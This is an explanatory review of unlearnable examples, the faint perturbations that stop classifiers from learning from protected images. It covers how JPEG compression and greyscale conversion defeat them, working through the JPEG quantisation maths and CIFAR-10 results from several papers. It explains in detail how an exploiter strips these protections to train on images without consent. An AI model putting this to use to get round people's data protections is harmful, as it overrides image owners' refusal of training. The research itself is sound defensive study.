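# Does JPEG compression defeat unlearnable examples? Lossy compression and the protection of images against unauthorised training

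## Unlearnable examples and the idea of stripping them by compression

An unlearnable example is a training image with a small added perturbation, usually too faint to see, that stops models trained on it from working on unaltered images. Someone who doesn't want their photographs used for training can perturb them before posting, so that a classifier trained on scraped copies does little better than guessing. Compressing the images with JPEG, the usual lossy format for photographs, removes the protection from most published unlearnable examples on small benchmarks. Some newer ones resist JPEG but may still fail if the person training the model cleans the images in other ways.

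Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as dog, ship and truck. A standard network trained on the untouched images labels about 95 per cent of new ones correctly, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 images that twelve earlier methods had perturbed, and got accuracies between 9 and 31 per cent. When they compressed the training images with JPEG first, accuracy rose to between 79 and 82 per cent for eleven of the twelve. The exception was CUDA, which filters the images instead of adding noise to them; accuracy reached only 43 per cent. With DUNE, the team's own new method, it reached only 29 per cent. DUNE was less effective against other ways of cleaning the images. ECLIPSE, which passes them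 through a diffusion model, raised accuracy to 57 per cent, and JPEG combined with a normalisation of each image's colour channels raised it to 68 per cent.

The strength of the compression matters too. *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced perturbations meant to work in both coarse and fine image detail, and tested them under JPEG combined with a filter that removes fine detail. JPEG's quality factor runs from 1 to 100, and lower values mean coarser rounding and more loss. A network trained on the perturbed images reached 11 per cent accuracy at quality factor 90 and 55 per cent at quality factor 10, compared with 82 per cent for unperturbed images given the same treatment at quality factor 10.

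### The protector and the exploiter

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) has the clearest names for the two parties, the protector and the exploiter. The protector perturbs images before publishing them. The exploiter collects the images and trains on them without permission. A countermeasure is anything the exploiter does to the images or the training to undo the protection.

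Other papers assign the roles of "attacker" and "defender" differently. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the term, calls the protector the defender. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) calls the same party the poisoner or attacker, and the exploiter the victim. Wang and colleagues also protect images, but use "defenses" to mean the exploiter's countermeasures. The perturbed images have several names too. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) lists availability attacks, perturbative availability poisons, generalization attacks and delusive attacks.

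In the setting that Huang and colleagues describe, the protector adds the perturbation before upload, cannot revise it afterwards, and has no control over how the exploiter trains. The protector usually does not know which network the exploiter will use either, so most methods compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, which the protector trains as a stand-in, and rely on the effect carrying over to other networks. The image must also stay fit for ordinary use, so the usual perturbation budget lets the protector change each pixel's red, green and blue values, which range from 0 to 255, by at most 8.

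Within that budget the protector faces a problem with two levels. The exploiter will train whichever model best fits the perturbed images. The protector wants perturbations for which that model, the best one for the perturbed data, does as badly as possible on clean data:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le 8/255}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(F(x;\theta^*(\delta)),y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)$$

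Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its label and $\delta_i$ its perturbation. $F$ is the network, $\theta$ its weights, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The right-hand part describes the exploiter's training run, and the left-hand part is the average loss on fresh, unaltered images from the distribution $D$.

Nobody can solve this problem directly for a deep network. Fowl and colleagues explain that the protector would have to differentiate through the exploiter's entire training run to learn how a small change in the perturbations affects the clean loss, and would have to repeat this for every step of improvement. Published methods therefore solve an easier problem instead.

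Researchers measure protection by clean test accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the exploiter's model labels correctly. Low accuracy means that the protection worked, and high accuracy means that a countermeasure undid it. Fowl and colleagues count accuracy below chance as even stronger protection, whereas *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* treats chance, which is 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, as the ideal.

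### Error-minimising noise

Huang and colleagues started from the way a network learns. Training adjusts the weights in proportion to how wrong the current predictions are, so an image whose loss is already near zero changes almost nothing. If a perturbation could bring the loss down before the network had learned anything from the picture itself, there would seem to be nothing left to learn. They therefore searched for perturbations that lower the training loss, and called them error-minimising noise. The objective contains two minimisations, one over the surrogate's weights and one over the perturbations:

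$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le 8/255} L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)$$

The procedure alternates between them. On CIFAR-10, with a separate perturbation for each image, it runs like this:

1. Train the surrogate, a common image network called ResNet-18, for ten steps on the images with their current perturbations.
2. Hold the surrogate fixed and alter every image in 20 small steps. Each step moves every pixel value by a tenth of the budget in the direction that lowers the surrogate's loss on the correct label, then cuts back any total change that exceeds the budget.
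3. Measure the surrogate's error on the perturbed images. Stop if it has fallen below 1 per cent; otherwise return to the first step.

The bursts of training are deliberately short. A surrogate that had already learned to recognise the pictures would presumably leave the perturbations little loss to remove. The procedure does not use the clean loss, which is what the protector cares about, but experiments showed that this loss rises. A new ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images scored 19.93 per cent on clean test images, against 94.77 after training on the originals. The effect carried over to DenseNet-121, which scored about 20 per cent, and less strongly to the older VGG-11, which scored 29.

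Huang and colleagues also tried adding a single pattern to all the images in each class. This took less computation and was slightly stronger, at 16.42 per cent, but a repeated pattern is easier to find. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* that if one image leaks, the exploiter can remove the pattern from all the related ones.

### Error-maximising noise

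Fowl and colleagues went the other way. They took a network that had already finished training on clean images, froze it, and altered each picture so that the network got it wrong. In one version they simply raised the loss on the true label. In the other they aimed each class at a particular wrong one:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le 8/255}\ \sum_i L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),g(y_i))$$

In this formula $\theta^*$ stands for the frozen weights, and $g$ assigns each class a different class, so all the dog images might move towards "cat". The published images keep their true labels. The method takes 250 small steps per image and needs no alternation, because the network never changes. But the protector needs a network trained on clean data of the same kind, which Fowl and colleagues think is reasonable to expect of a social media company.

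A ResNet-18 trained on images with noise designed to raise the loss scored 6.25 per cent on clean CIFAR-10 images, well below chance. With noise aimed at a wrong class, it scored 7.25 per cent. The difference was large only on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and over a million images. There, a network trained on clean data scored 66.56 per cent, compared with 36.63 per cent for the loss-raising noise and 1.45 per cent for the noise aimed at a wrong class. Fowl and colleagues suspect that noise without a target pushes images into a small number of classes and so carries less information about the label.

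A network that had learned nothing would score about 10 per cent, so accuracy below that suggests that the exploiter's network learned something misleading. Fowl and colleagues argue that the perturbation on a dog contains real features of cats, too faint for people to see but useful to a network. The exploiter's network learns to connect those features with the label "dog", and then calls clean cats dogs. Its mistakes support this explanation, because it confused exactly the classes that the frozen network had confused. When Fowl and colleagues gave the perturbed images the wrong labels that the noise pointed to, clean accuracy rose from 6.25 to 75.69 per cent. An exploiter could not relabel the images this way without the frozen network.

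Huang and colleagues had earlier found that error-maximising noise, computed image by image, did not stop networks from learning, which seems to contradict the result of Fowl and colleagues. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* attributes the difference to the number of steps used to compute the noise for each image, which was 20 for Huang and colleagues and 250 for Fowl and colleagues.

### Why both kinds act as shortcuts

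Oddly, both methods ruin the training, though one lowers the loss and the other raises it. The usual explanation is that each creates a shortcut, a simple pattern that predicts the training label, and the network learns this pattern instead of the image's content. Shortcuts also arise by accident. For example, a network that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass and fail to recognise a cow anywhere else.

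Yu and colleagues tested the explanation by training a linear classifier on the perturbations alone, giving each one the label of its image. A linear classifier only multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, and it could fit just 49.9 per cent of the clean CIFAR-10 training images. It fitted 100 per cent of the perturbations when the noise was error-minimising or aimed at a wrong class, and 91.5 per cent when the noise was error-maximising without a target. The noise therefore encoded the label in a far simpler form than the pictures did.

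That might still have been a side effect, so they made noise with no surrogate and no optimisation. They drew random points in a separate cluster for each class, enlarged each coordinate into a small square patch, and added the result to the images. A ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 13.54 per cent, against 94.69 on clean data. Generating the noise for CIFAR-10 took under three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise. This is good evidence that a linearly readable label is enough to spoil training. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* adds to that evidence by using a linear classifier as the surrogate. Its method takes less than a minute on one graphics processor and reduces a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11 to 12.77 per cent. The paper also reports that networks trained on older kinds of unlearnable data behave more like linear models.

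Linear separability is not necessary for a perturbation to work, however. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) presents a perturbation that works although no linear classifier can separate it by class. The paper also finds that networks trained on unlearnable data learn useful features of the images, and that reweighting those features can give high test performance. Low clean test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network learned nothing from the images.

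### Training time, test time and the step to compression

Error-maximising noise is made in the same way as an adversarial example, so the two are easy to confuse. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a trained model mislabel it. The model's weights do not change, and it still labels other pictures correctly. An unlearnable example acts during training and makes the resulting model mislabel clean pictures. In experiments by Fowl and colleagues, the exploiter's network correctly labelled 99.99 per cent of the perturbed training pictures but only about 6 per cent of their clean originals.

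Training on unlearnable examples also differs from adversarial training, which makes models more robust by training them on adversarial examples. In that method, the trainer keeps recomputing the perturbations against the model as it learns, which makes the model insensitive to small changes. The protector's perturbations stay fixed, so the network can fit them.

The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups unlearnable examples with other protections that use adversarial perturbations for the owner's benefit. These include filters against face recognition and safeguards against image generators, the best known of which are Glaze and Nightshade.

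Compression was first used as a defence against test-time attacks. In 2016 and 2017 several groups used JPEG, smoothing and a reduced number of colour levels to weaken adversarial examples, on the assumption that such perturbations consist mostly of fine, high-frequency detail. Liu and colleagues applied the idea to training data in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, which puts the images through JPEG or greyscale conversion before training. This restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.73 per cent on average across twelve protection methods. In the notation above, the exploiter trains on $C(x_i+\delta_i)$ instead of $x_i+\delta_i$, where $C$ is the compression. If $C$ removes the shortcut but preserves enough of the pictured object, the network has to learn to recognise the object. The exploiter can do this without the original images or the protector's surrogate.

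The test-time work also showed that an attacker who knows images will be compressed can often design a perturbation that survives compression. A protector can try the same thing but, as Zhang and colleagues stress, must choose the perturbation before releasing the images, while the exploiter can decide afterwards how to process them.

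## What JPEG does to a small perturbation

JPEG treats a perturbation the same way as the image it was added to. It discards detail according to a fixed table of numbers, so anyone with the table can calculate which perturbations could survive compression.

### From pixels to rounded numbers

The JPEG standard, the International Telecommunication Union's *Digital Compression and Coding of Continuous-Tone Still Images* (1992), covers several kinds of compression. The usual lossy kind begins by converting each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values. Brightness is a weighted average (0.299 of the red, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue), and the colour values record how far the blue and the red differ from it. People see fine detail in brightness better than in colour, so most encoders then halve the resolution of the two colour channels in each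 direction. This discards three-quarters of the colour values, leaving one per channel for each square of four pixels.

The encoder next cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and subtracts 128 from every value, which turns mid-grey into zero. It then applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the 64 values of a block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns. The strength of each pattern is a DCT coefficient:

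$$S_{vu}=\frac14\,C_uC_v\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7}s_{yx}\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

Here $s_{yx}$ is the value in row $y$ and column $x$, $C_0$ is $1/\sqrt2$, and every other $C$ is 1. The indices $u$ and $v$ run from 0 to 7 and give the frequency across and down the block. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, and high ones describe changes from one pixel to the next. The coefficient $S_{00}$ has zero frequency in both directions and equals eight times the block's average.

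Apart from tiny arithmetic errors the DCT loses nothing, because the inverse transform brings back the same 64 values. Most of the loss occurs in the next step, where the encoder divides each coefficient by an entry $Q_{vu}$ from a table and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The decoder can only multiply back:

$$R_{vu}=Q_{vu}\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{S_{vu}}{Q_{vu}}\right)$$

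Suppose a coefficient is 70 and its table entry is 55. The encoder rounds the quotient, 1.27, to 1, and the decoder recovers 55. Any coefficient between −27.5 and 27.5 is decoded as zero. Das (2017), in *Defending AI with JPEG Compression*, attributes most of JPEG's saving in file size to this step, which also reduces image quality. The encoder then compresses the whole numbers losslessly, which has no effect on a perturbation.

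### How the quality factor sets the steps

A table entry is also the distance between neighbouring values that the decoder can recover, so it can be called the rounding step. The standard does not require particular steps, but it gives two example tables, one for brightness and one for colour, based on experiments on what people can see. ITU notes that if these steps are halved, the decoded image is usually almost indistinguishable from the original.

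The quality factor comes from software, namely the widely used library of the Independent JPEG Group. Debian's *jcparam.c*, a copy of the library's file of default settings, contains the standard brightness table, whose entries range from 10 among the low frequencies to 121 among the high ones. At quality 50 the library uses these numbers as they stand. For a lower quality factor $q$ it multiplies them by $50/q$, and for a higher one by $(100-q)/50$. It then rounds each result to a whole number between 1 and 255. Quality 10, or JPEG-10 for short, therefore multiplies the table by 5 and cuts off anything above 255, which gives these rounding steps for brightness:

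$$\begin{pmatrix}
\mathbf{80}&\mathbf{55}&\mathbf{50}&\mathbf{80}&\mathbf{120}&200&255&255\\
\mathbf{60}&\mathbf{60}&\mathbf{70}&\mathbf{95}&130&255&255&255\\
\mathbf{70}&\mathbf{65}&\mathbf{80}&\mathbf{120}&200&255&255&255\\
\mathbf{70}&\mathbf{85}&\mathbf{110}&145&255&255&255&255\\
\mathbf{90}&\mathbf{110}&185&255&255&255&255&255\\
\mathbf{120}&175&255&255&255&255&255&255\\
245&255&255&255&255&255&255&255\\
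255&255&255&255&255&255&255&255
\end{pmatrix}$$

The top left step applies to $S_{00}$, and frequency rises to the right and downwards. The library's default quality of 75 halves the original table, and quality 90 divides it by 5. Other programs can use their own tables, so "quality 10" in one program may remove more or less than in another.

### Which perturbations rounding removes

The protector may change each red, green and blue value by at most 8. Brightness is a weighted average of the three, so it also changes by at most 8. Over the 64 pixels of a block, the change in brightness then has a norm (the square root of the sum of the squares) of at most

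$$\sqrt{64\times 8^2}=64.$$

The DCT preserves this norm, and no single coefficient can exceed the norm of the whole set, so a perturbation within the budget can change a brightness coefficient by at most 64.

If a coefficient is zero in the clean picture, as most high-frequency ones are in a patch of clear sky, the perturbation has to change it by at least half a rounding step, or JPEG rounds it back to zero. At JPEG-10, a table entry of 24 becomes a step of 120, and half of that, 60, is within the budget. An entry of 26 becomes a step of 130, and half of that, 65, is slightly more than the budget allows. Of the 64 entries, 45 are 26 or more, and no perturbation within the budget can survive in those coefficients wherever the clean value is zero.

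The 19 exceptions are in bold, all towards the low-frequency corner. This number is slightly too high, because the most that a perturbation can move a coefficient depends on the wave pattern and lies between about 52.5 and 64. Using the exact limits raises the number of unreachable coefficients from 45 to 48.

A perturbation can come near these limits only if it puts nearly all of its strength into one wave pattern. If it changes every pixel by the full 8 but spreads the effect evenly over the 64 patterns, each coefficient moves by only $64/\sqrt{64}=8$. The smallest half step at JPEG-10 is 25, so compression at that setting would completely remove such a perturbation from a featureless patch.

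Milder compression quickly loses this guarantee:

| Quality factor | Smallest brightness step | Largest brightness step | Coefficients with half a step above 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 255 | 45 |
| 30 | 17 | 201 | 21 |
| 50 | 10 | 121 | 0 |
| 75 | 5 | 61 | 0 |
| 90 | 2 | 24 | 0 |

At quality 90 the largest half step is 12. A perturbation concentrated on any one coefficient can move it by at least 52.5, so it can survive at any frequency. A perturbation spread evenly across frequencies would still exceed the half step at most of the low frequencies, but not at the highest ones.

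The following table uses simple patterns to show the difference between coarse and fine perturbations. Each pattern is added to a flat mid-grey block, whose coefficients are all zero beforehand, and the row shows what happens to the coefficient that changes most.

| Change to the block | Coefficient before compression | After JPEG-10 | After quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel checkerboard, 8 levels lighter and 8 darker | 52.5 | 0 (step 255) | 60 (step 20) |
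| Left half 8 levels lighter, right half 8 darker | 58 | 55 (step 55) | 58 (step 2) |
| Whole block 8 levels lighter | 64 | 80 (step 80) | 63 (step 3) |
| Whole block 4 levels lighter | 32 | 0 (step 80) | 33 (step 3) |

The checkerboard and the split block change every pixel by the same amount, yet JPEG-10 erases the checkerboard and preserves most of the split. It also strengthens the uniform change of 8 levels, because it rounds that change's DCT coefficient from 64 up to 80 rather than down to zero.

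Less of the perturbation survives in colour than in brightness. The two colour values also change by at most 8 under the usual budget, and averaging over four pixels cannot increase the change. However, only six entries in Debian's copy of the colour table are below 26. At JPEG-10, the perturbation therefore cannot change the rounded values of the other 58 of the 64 coefficients wherever their clean value is zero.

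A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, three for each of its 1,024 pixels. Its brightness channel fills 16 blocks, and under the exact limits a perturbation could survive on its own in 16 coefficients of each block. JPEG reduces the resolution of the two colour channels, so each fills only four blocks, with at most six such coefficients per block. The total is therefore at most 304 coefficients, 256 for brightness and up to 48 for colour. Greyscale conversion, the other half of Image Shortcut Squeezing, removes the colour channels but leaves the brightness channel unchanged.

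### Why a shared low-frequency shift survives

So far every clean coefficient has been zero. Real pictures have many nonzero coefficients, especially at low frequencies, where lighting and large shapes make the values vary widely. For instance, $S_{00}$ ranges from −1,024 for a black block to 1,016 for a white one. At JPEG-10 its step is 80, so the range covers about 25 steps.

This variation changes what rounding does to a small shift. The lowest horizontal frequency has a table entry of 11, which becomes a step of 55 at JPEG-10. If the protector adds 10 to this coefficient in all 5,000 training images of dogs, rounding removes the 10 wherever the clean coefficient is zero. But where the clean coefficient is 20, the total is 30, which is past the half step of 27.5, so the decoder recovers 55 instead of 0.

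How often that happens depends on where the clean coefficients lie between one recoverable value and the next. Assume that they are spread evenly over that interval and that their position has nothing to do with the perturbation. The points at which rounding switches from one value to the next are 55 apart. A shift of 10 therefore carries a coefficient across such a point in 10 of every 55 cases, or about 18 per cent of the images, and the recovered value then jumps by 55. In the other 82 per cent, the shift has no effect. The average change over the class is

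$$\frac{10}{55}\times 55=10,$$

which is exactly the shift that the protector added. The same cancellation works for a shift $d$ and a step $Q$ of any size. Rounding turns a small change in every image into a large change in some images and none in the rest.

Over thousands of images, this average varies little by chance. If the positions in different images are independent and the shift $d$ is smaller than the step $Q$, the typical error in the average change over $N$ images is $\sqrt{d(Q-d)/N}$. For the dogs this is $\sqrt{10\times45/5000}=0.3$, which is small compared with the shift of 10.

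The assumption of an even spread fails when the clean coefficients crowd around zero, because few of them then lie near a switching point. The size of the loss follows from their distribution. If $f$ is its density, the share of a very small shift that survives on average is

$$Q\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty} f\!\left(\tfrac{Q}{2}+kQ\right),$$

since rounding can register the shift only at the switching points, and each crossing is worth a full step. The next table evaluates this for two distributions centred on zero. One is the normal bell curve, and the other is the Laplace distribution, a common model for DCT coefficients, which has a sharper peak and longer tails. The spread is the standard deviation.

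| Spread of the clean coefficients | Share of a small shift kept, normal | Share kept, Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 100% | 98% |
| 1 step | 100% | 92% |
| Half a step | 99% | 73% |
| A quarter of a step | 43% | 34% |
| A tenth of a step | below 0.01% | 1% |

As the quantisation step grows, the fraction of a small shift that a coefficient keeps falls quite abruptly from nearly all to nearly none. A coefficient with a spread of 25 keeps between 73 and 99 per cent of the shift if its step is 50, the smallest at JPEG-10, but about 1 per cent at most if its step is 255. The gap is wider in natural pictures, because their low-frequency coefficients vary more than their high-frequency ones and also get the smaller steps.

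A network has to predict the label of one image at a time, so a shift in the class average is a useful shortcut only if it stands out against the ordinary variation between images. Suppose that variation has a standard deviation of 100. Rounding with a step of 55 adds an error with a standard deviation of about 16, which brings the combined standard deviation to about 101. The shift of 10 is therefore almost as easy to detect after compression as before. It is hard to detect from one coefficient in either case, so the protector has to add up small shifts over many coefficients.

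A linear classifier, such as those Yu and colleagues trained on perturbations, does this kind of adding up. If every coefficient keeps its shift on average, so does the classifier's weighted sum, even when the perturbations differ from image to image. The averaging argument does not apply to a shortcut that depends on exact relations between neighbouring pixels, which are mostly carried by high frequencies.

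A protector who knows the quantisation table can deliberately push coefficients past the points where their rounded values change. Standard gradient-based optimisation does not work through the rounding step, so this usually requires a differentiable version of JPEG that replaces rounding with a smoother function.

Image size probably matters too. One block spans a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but a two-hundredth of the width of a 1,600-pixel-wide photograph. Large photographs tend to change little over eight pixels, so their coefficients other than $S_{00}$ should be closer to zero. The same compression, applied at full size, should then remove more of a perturbation that varies within blocks. A perturbation that changes slowly across the whole picture would mostly affect $S_{00}$, where the averaging argument is strongest.

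### Earlier tests on adversarial examples

In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) took a network already trained on ImageNet and perturbed the validation images with the fast gradient sign method. In a single step, this method moves every pixel value by the same amount in the direction that raises the network's loss. They then compressed the images at quality 75.

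The network labelled 58 per cent of the clean images correctly. Perturbations of size 1 (on the scale of 0 to 255) cut this to 23 per cent, and JPEG raised it back to 48. At size 5, JPEG raised accuracy only from 11 to 26 per cent, and at size 10 from 9 to 17. Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the same strength would help. They took the changes that JPEG had made to the images perturbed at size 1, shuffled them, and added them to those images instead of compressing them. Accuracy fell to 7 per cent, so JPEG's benefit depended on where in the image it made its changes.

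They wrote that they did not yet understand why JPEG reversed the small perturbations. Rounding explains at least part of this, assuming the standard brightness table. A perturbation of size 1 can move a coefficient by at most 8, which is less than half a rounding step for 43 of the 64 brightness coefficients at quality 75. At size 5 the limit is 40, and the largest half step is 30.5, so a perturbation can change the rounded value of any coefficient.

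*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) compares perturbations made in one step with others built up over many small steps. It introduces the destruction rate, the share of perturbed images that a network labels correctly again after a transformation such as blurring or compression. The rate covers only images that the network labels correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed.

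Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) report in *Feature Squeezing* that JPEG-10 undid at most 30 per cent of the successful single-step examples at size 16 in these experiments. At that size, a perturbation can move a coefficient by about 105 to 128, depending on the wave pattern. Where the clean value is zero, JPEG-10 is therefore certain to erase the change in only 38 of the 64 brightness coefficients, compared with 48 at size 8.

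The 30 per cent figure does not apply to all strong attacks. Kurakin and colleagues found that blur, noise and JPEG could undo 80 to 90 per cent of perturbations of the same size when many small steps had produced them. Before any transformation, these iterative perturbations did more damage than single-step ones. In a test on randomly chosen images, the network still labelled 36 per cent correctly after a single-step perturbation, but only 1 per cent after an iterative one aimed at the least likely class. When the team printed the images and photographed the prints, the destruction rate was 12.5 per cent for the single-step images and 72.2 per cent for the iterative ones. They suggest that iterative methods find subtler patterns, which such transformations break more easily.

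That may matter for protecting images, since both error-minimising and error-maximising noise are made in many small steps. But noise made this way need not be subtle. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) presents a way to make adversarial examples withstand random noise. The resulting examples also survived rotation, blur and JPEG compression much better than ordinary ones, although the method wasn't designed for those transformations.

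JPEG rounds an image the same way whether the image goes to a finished network or into a training set, so a perturbation's size and fineness should have the same effects in both cases. But an adversarial example has to succeed in each particular image, so if the necessary change survives compression in only 18 per cent of images, the attack fails on the other 82 per cent. A shortcut only has to be consistent across a class, not decisive in any one image, because training adjusts the weights to whatever regularities remain in the compressed images. A perturbation could therefore be too weak after JPEG to fool a finished network and still spoil the training of a new one.

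The exploiter can also compress images more harshly than someone defending a finished network, who has to compress gently or the network will start to misread ordinary pictures. Xu and colleagues point out that the JPEG-10 experiments did not measure this loss of accuracy. Das reduced it by retraining networks on JPEG images of several qualities, which he called vaccination, and combining their predictions. An exploiter trains on the compressed images anyway, so the network can adapt to JPEG's distortions as it learns. This allows compression harsh enough to remove most high-frequency perturbations, as long as the pictures keep enough detail to learn from. The rounding calculation gives only the strength of the remaining signal, so training experiments are needed to determine whether what is left of the shortcut is still easier to learn than the pictured object.

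## How well compression restored accuracy in the main experiments

For *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu and colleagues perturbed all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with each of twelve protection methods and trained a ResNet-18 on each perturbed set for 60 passes through the data. They then repeated the training with the images converted to greyscale, and again with them compressed at JPEG-10. The test images stayed clean and uncompressed. If a protection method used a surrogate, it was also a ResNet-18, so the protector had the advantage of knowing the exploiter's network design.

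Nine of the methods changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels, the usual limit. One changed a single pixel in each image. The other two limited the norm of the whole perturbation to 1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that norm, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 4.6 levels.

The table gives clean test accuracy, in per cent, for unprotected images and for three of the methods.

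| Training images | No countermeasure | Greyscale | JPEG-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 94.68 | 92.41 | 85.38 |
| Error-minimising noise | 21.05 | 93.01 | 81.50 |
| Noise aimed at a wrong class (TAP) | 8.17 | 9.11 | 83.87 |
| Linear class patterns (LSP) | 19.07 | 82.47 | 83.01 |

Fowl and colleagues developed TAP (targeted adversarial poisoning), and Yu and colleagues developed LSP (linearly separable perturbations), which uses random-patch noise. The accuracies for LSP differ in other tables of *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (78.69 per cent after JPEG-10 and 75.77 per cent after greyscale), so differences of a few points between methods mean little.

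Across all twelve methods, accuracy averaged 32 per cent with no countermeasure, 63 per cent with greyscale and 82 per cent with JPEG-10. Two of the methods gave little protection even with no countermeasure, as networks trained on their images scored 72 and 89 per cent. Without these two, the average is 22 per cent with no countermeasure and 81 per cent with JPEG-10.

JPEG-10 was least effective against neural tangent generalization attacks (NTGA), a method that computes its noise from a mathematical approximation of very wide networks. Accuracy rose from 42 to 69 per cent with JPEG-10 and to 74 per cent with greyscale. An exploiter who doesn't know which method the protector used can apply greyscale and JPEG-10 together. The combination gave 70 per cent accuracy against NTGA and 79 to 83 per cent against each of the other eleven methods.

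None of these methods was designed to withstand compression, and Liu and colleagues had mixed results when they adapted two of them to it.

JPEG-10 removed more of the protection than two other treatments that degrade the image. A median filter, which replaces each value with the median of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, reduced accuracy on unprotected images to 85.94 per cent, almost exactly as JPEG-10 did, but gave an average of only 47 per cent on protected images. Reducing each colour channel to four levels gave 57 per cent on protected images.

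Adversarial training came closer to JPEG, with an average accuracy of 76 per cent. It fell behind only because it failed against the single-pixel method, where accuracy was 14 per cent. Over the other eleven methods, adversarial training and JPEG-10 both averaged about 82 per cent, but training on compressed images took a seventh of the time.

### What compression costs the exploiter

One way to judge an accuracy of 82 per cent is to compare it with the 85.38 per cent that a network reaches on unprotected images after the same JPEG-10 compression. By this measure, compression restores nearly all of the lost accuracy. The average shortfall is 3.4 points, and ten of the twelve methods come within 4 points of the unprotected score.

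The average accuracy after compression can also be compared with the 94.68 per cent that the exploiter could have reached with the original, uncompressed images. It falls short by 12.7 points, of which 9.3 come from the compression itself. A network trained on the compressed protected images mislabels about 18 per cent of clean pictures instead of 5, more than three times as many. The exploiter can therefore still train on the protected images, but the resulting model is less accurate.

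Greyscale reduced accuracy much less, by only 2.3 points on unprotected images. Against error-minimising noise, it brought accuracy to 93.01 per cent, within 2 points of the score on untouched data. An exploiter who recognised this kind of noise could therefore use greyscale and lose very little accuracy.

How much accuracy JPEG removes depends on the task. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes, so a network has to make finer distinctions. JPEG-10 reduced accuracy on the unprotected images from 77.44 to 57.79 per cent. For seven protected versions, accuracy after JPEG was between 53 and 59 per cent, again close to the score for compressed unprotected images and far from the original one. An eighth result, 83.77 per cent for TAP, exceeds the score on clean data and looks like a misprint. For error-minimising noise, greyscale restored accuracy to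 67.46 per cent, more than JPEG did.

The exploiter can avoid some of this loss by compressing only the training images. When Liu and colleagues compressed the test images as well, accuracy fell from 85.38 to 79.56 per cent for unprotected data and by 2 to 10 points for each protected set, so matching the test images to the training images did not make up for the lost detail.

### Why greyscale removes some noise and JPEG removes the rest

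Converting images to greyscale nearly undid the protection from error-minimising noise but had no effect on TAP. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how long the surrogate trains before the protector computes the noise. Networks tend to learn smooth, low-frequency patterns early in training and fine-grained ones later, so the noise should be smooth if the surrogate was trained briefly and fine-grained if it was fully trained.

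To check this, they computed noise on surrogates trained for 1, 2, 3, 30 and 60 passes, once to lower the loss and once to raise it. In both cases the patterns became finer as the surrogate trained longer. They judged this by looking at pictures of the noise, which is weak evidence on its own, but the training results are consistent with it. Of the twelve methods, five use a briefly trained surrogate, and greyscale restored more accuracy than JPEG for all of them. JPEG restored more for all four methods that use a fully trained surrogate.

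One of those four, hypocritical perturbations, separates the effect of the surrogate from that of the loss. These perturbations lower the training loss, as error-minimising noise does, but use a surrogate that has finished training on clean data. Greyscale lowered accuracy on them from 71.54 to 61.86 per cent, while JPEG raised it to 85.45 per cent. The surrogate's training, rather than whether the noise raises or lowers the loss, seems to determine which kind of compression works.

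The smooth patterns also differ strongly between the red, green and blue channels, and this is what makes them vulnerable to greyscale. Suppose the noise raises red by 8 levels and lowers green by 4 across part of an image. With the weights given earlier, brightness changes by

$$0.299\times 8-0.587\times 4\approx 0.04,$$

which is practically nothing. A pattern that is plain in colour disappears when only brightness remains.

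Liu and colleagues tried other ways of merging the channels for error-minimising noise. A plain average of the three gave 91.83 per cent accuracy, and copying a single channel into all three gave between 86.60 and 87.91 per cent, depending on the channel. Copying keeps that channel's pattern at full strength, so most of the shortcut must have been in the differences between channels.

Methods without a surrogate can take either form. LSP consists of flat patches, and greyscale and JPEG-10 were about equally effective against it. Autoregressive noise has a fine texture that repeats across the image. Greyscale gave only 34.04 per cent accuracy against it, while JPEG gave 85.15 per cent.

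Combining a smooth pattern with a fine one did not help the protector. Liu and colleagues averaged error-minimising noise and TAP, and a network trained on the result reached 36.07 per cent accuracy with no countermeasure. Greyscale lowered accuracy to 18.93 per cent, presumably because it removed the smooth part and left only the fine part. JPEG-10 alone raised accuracy to 84.62 per cent.

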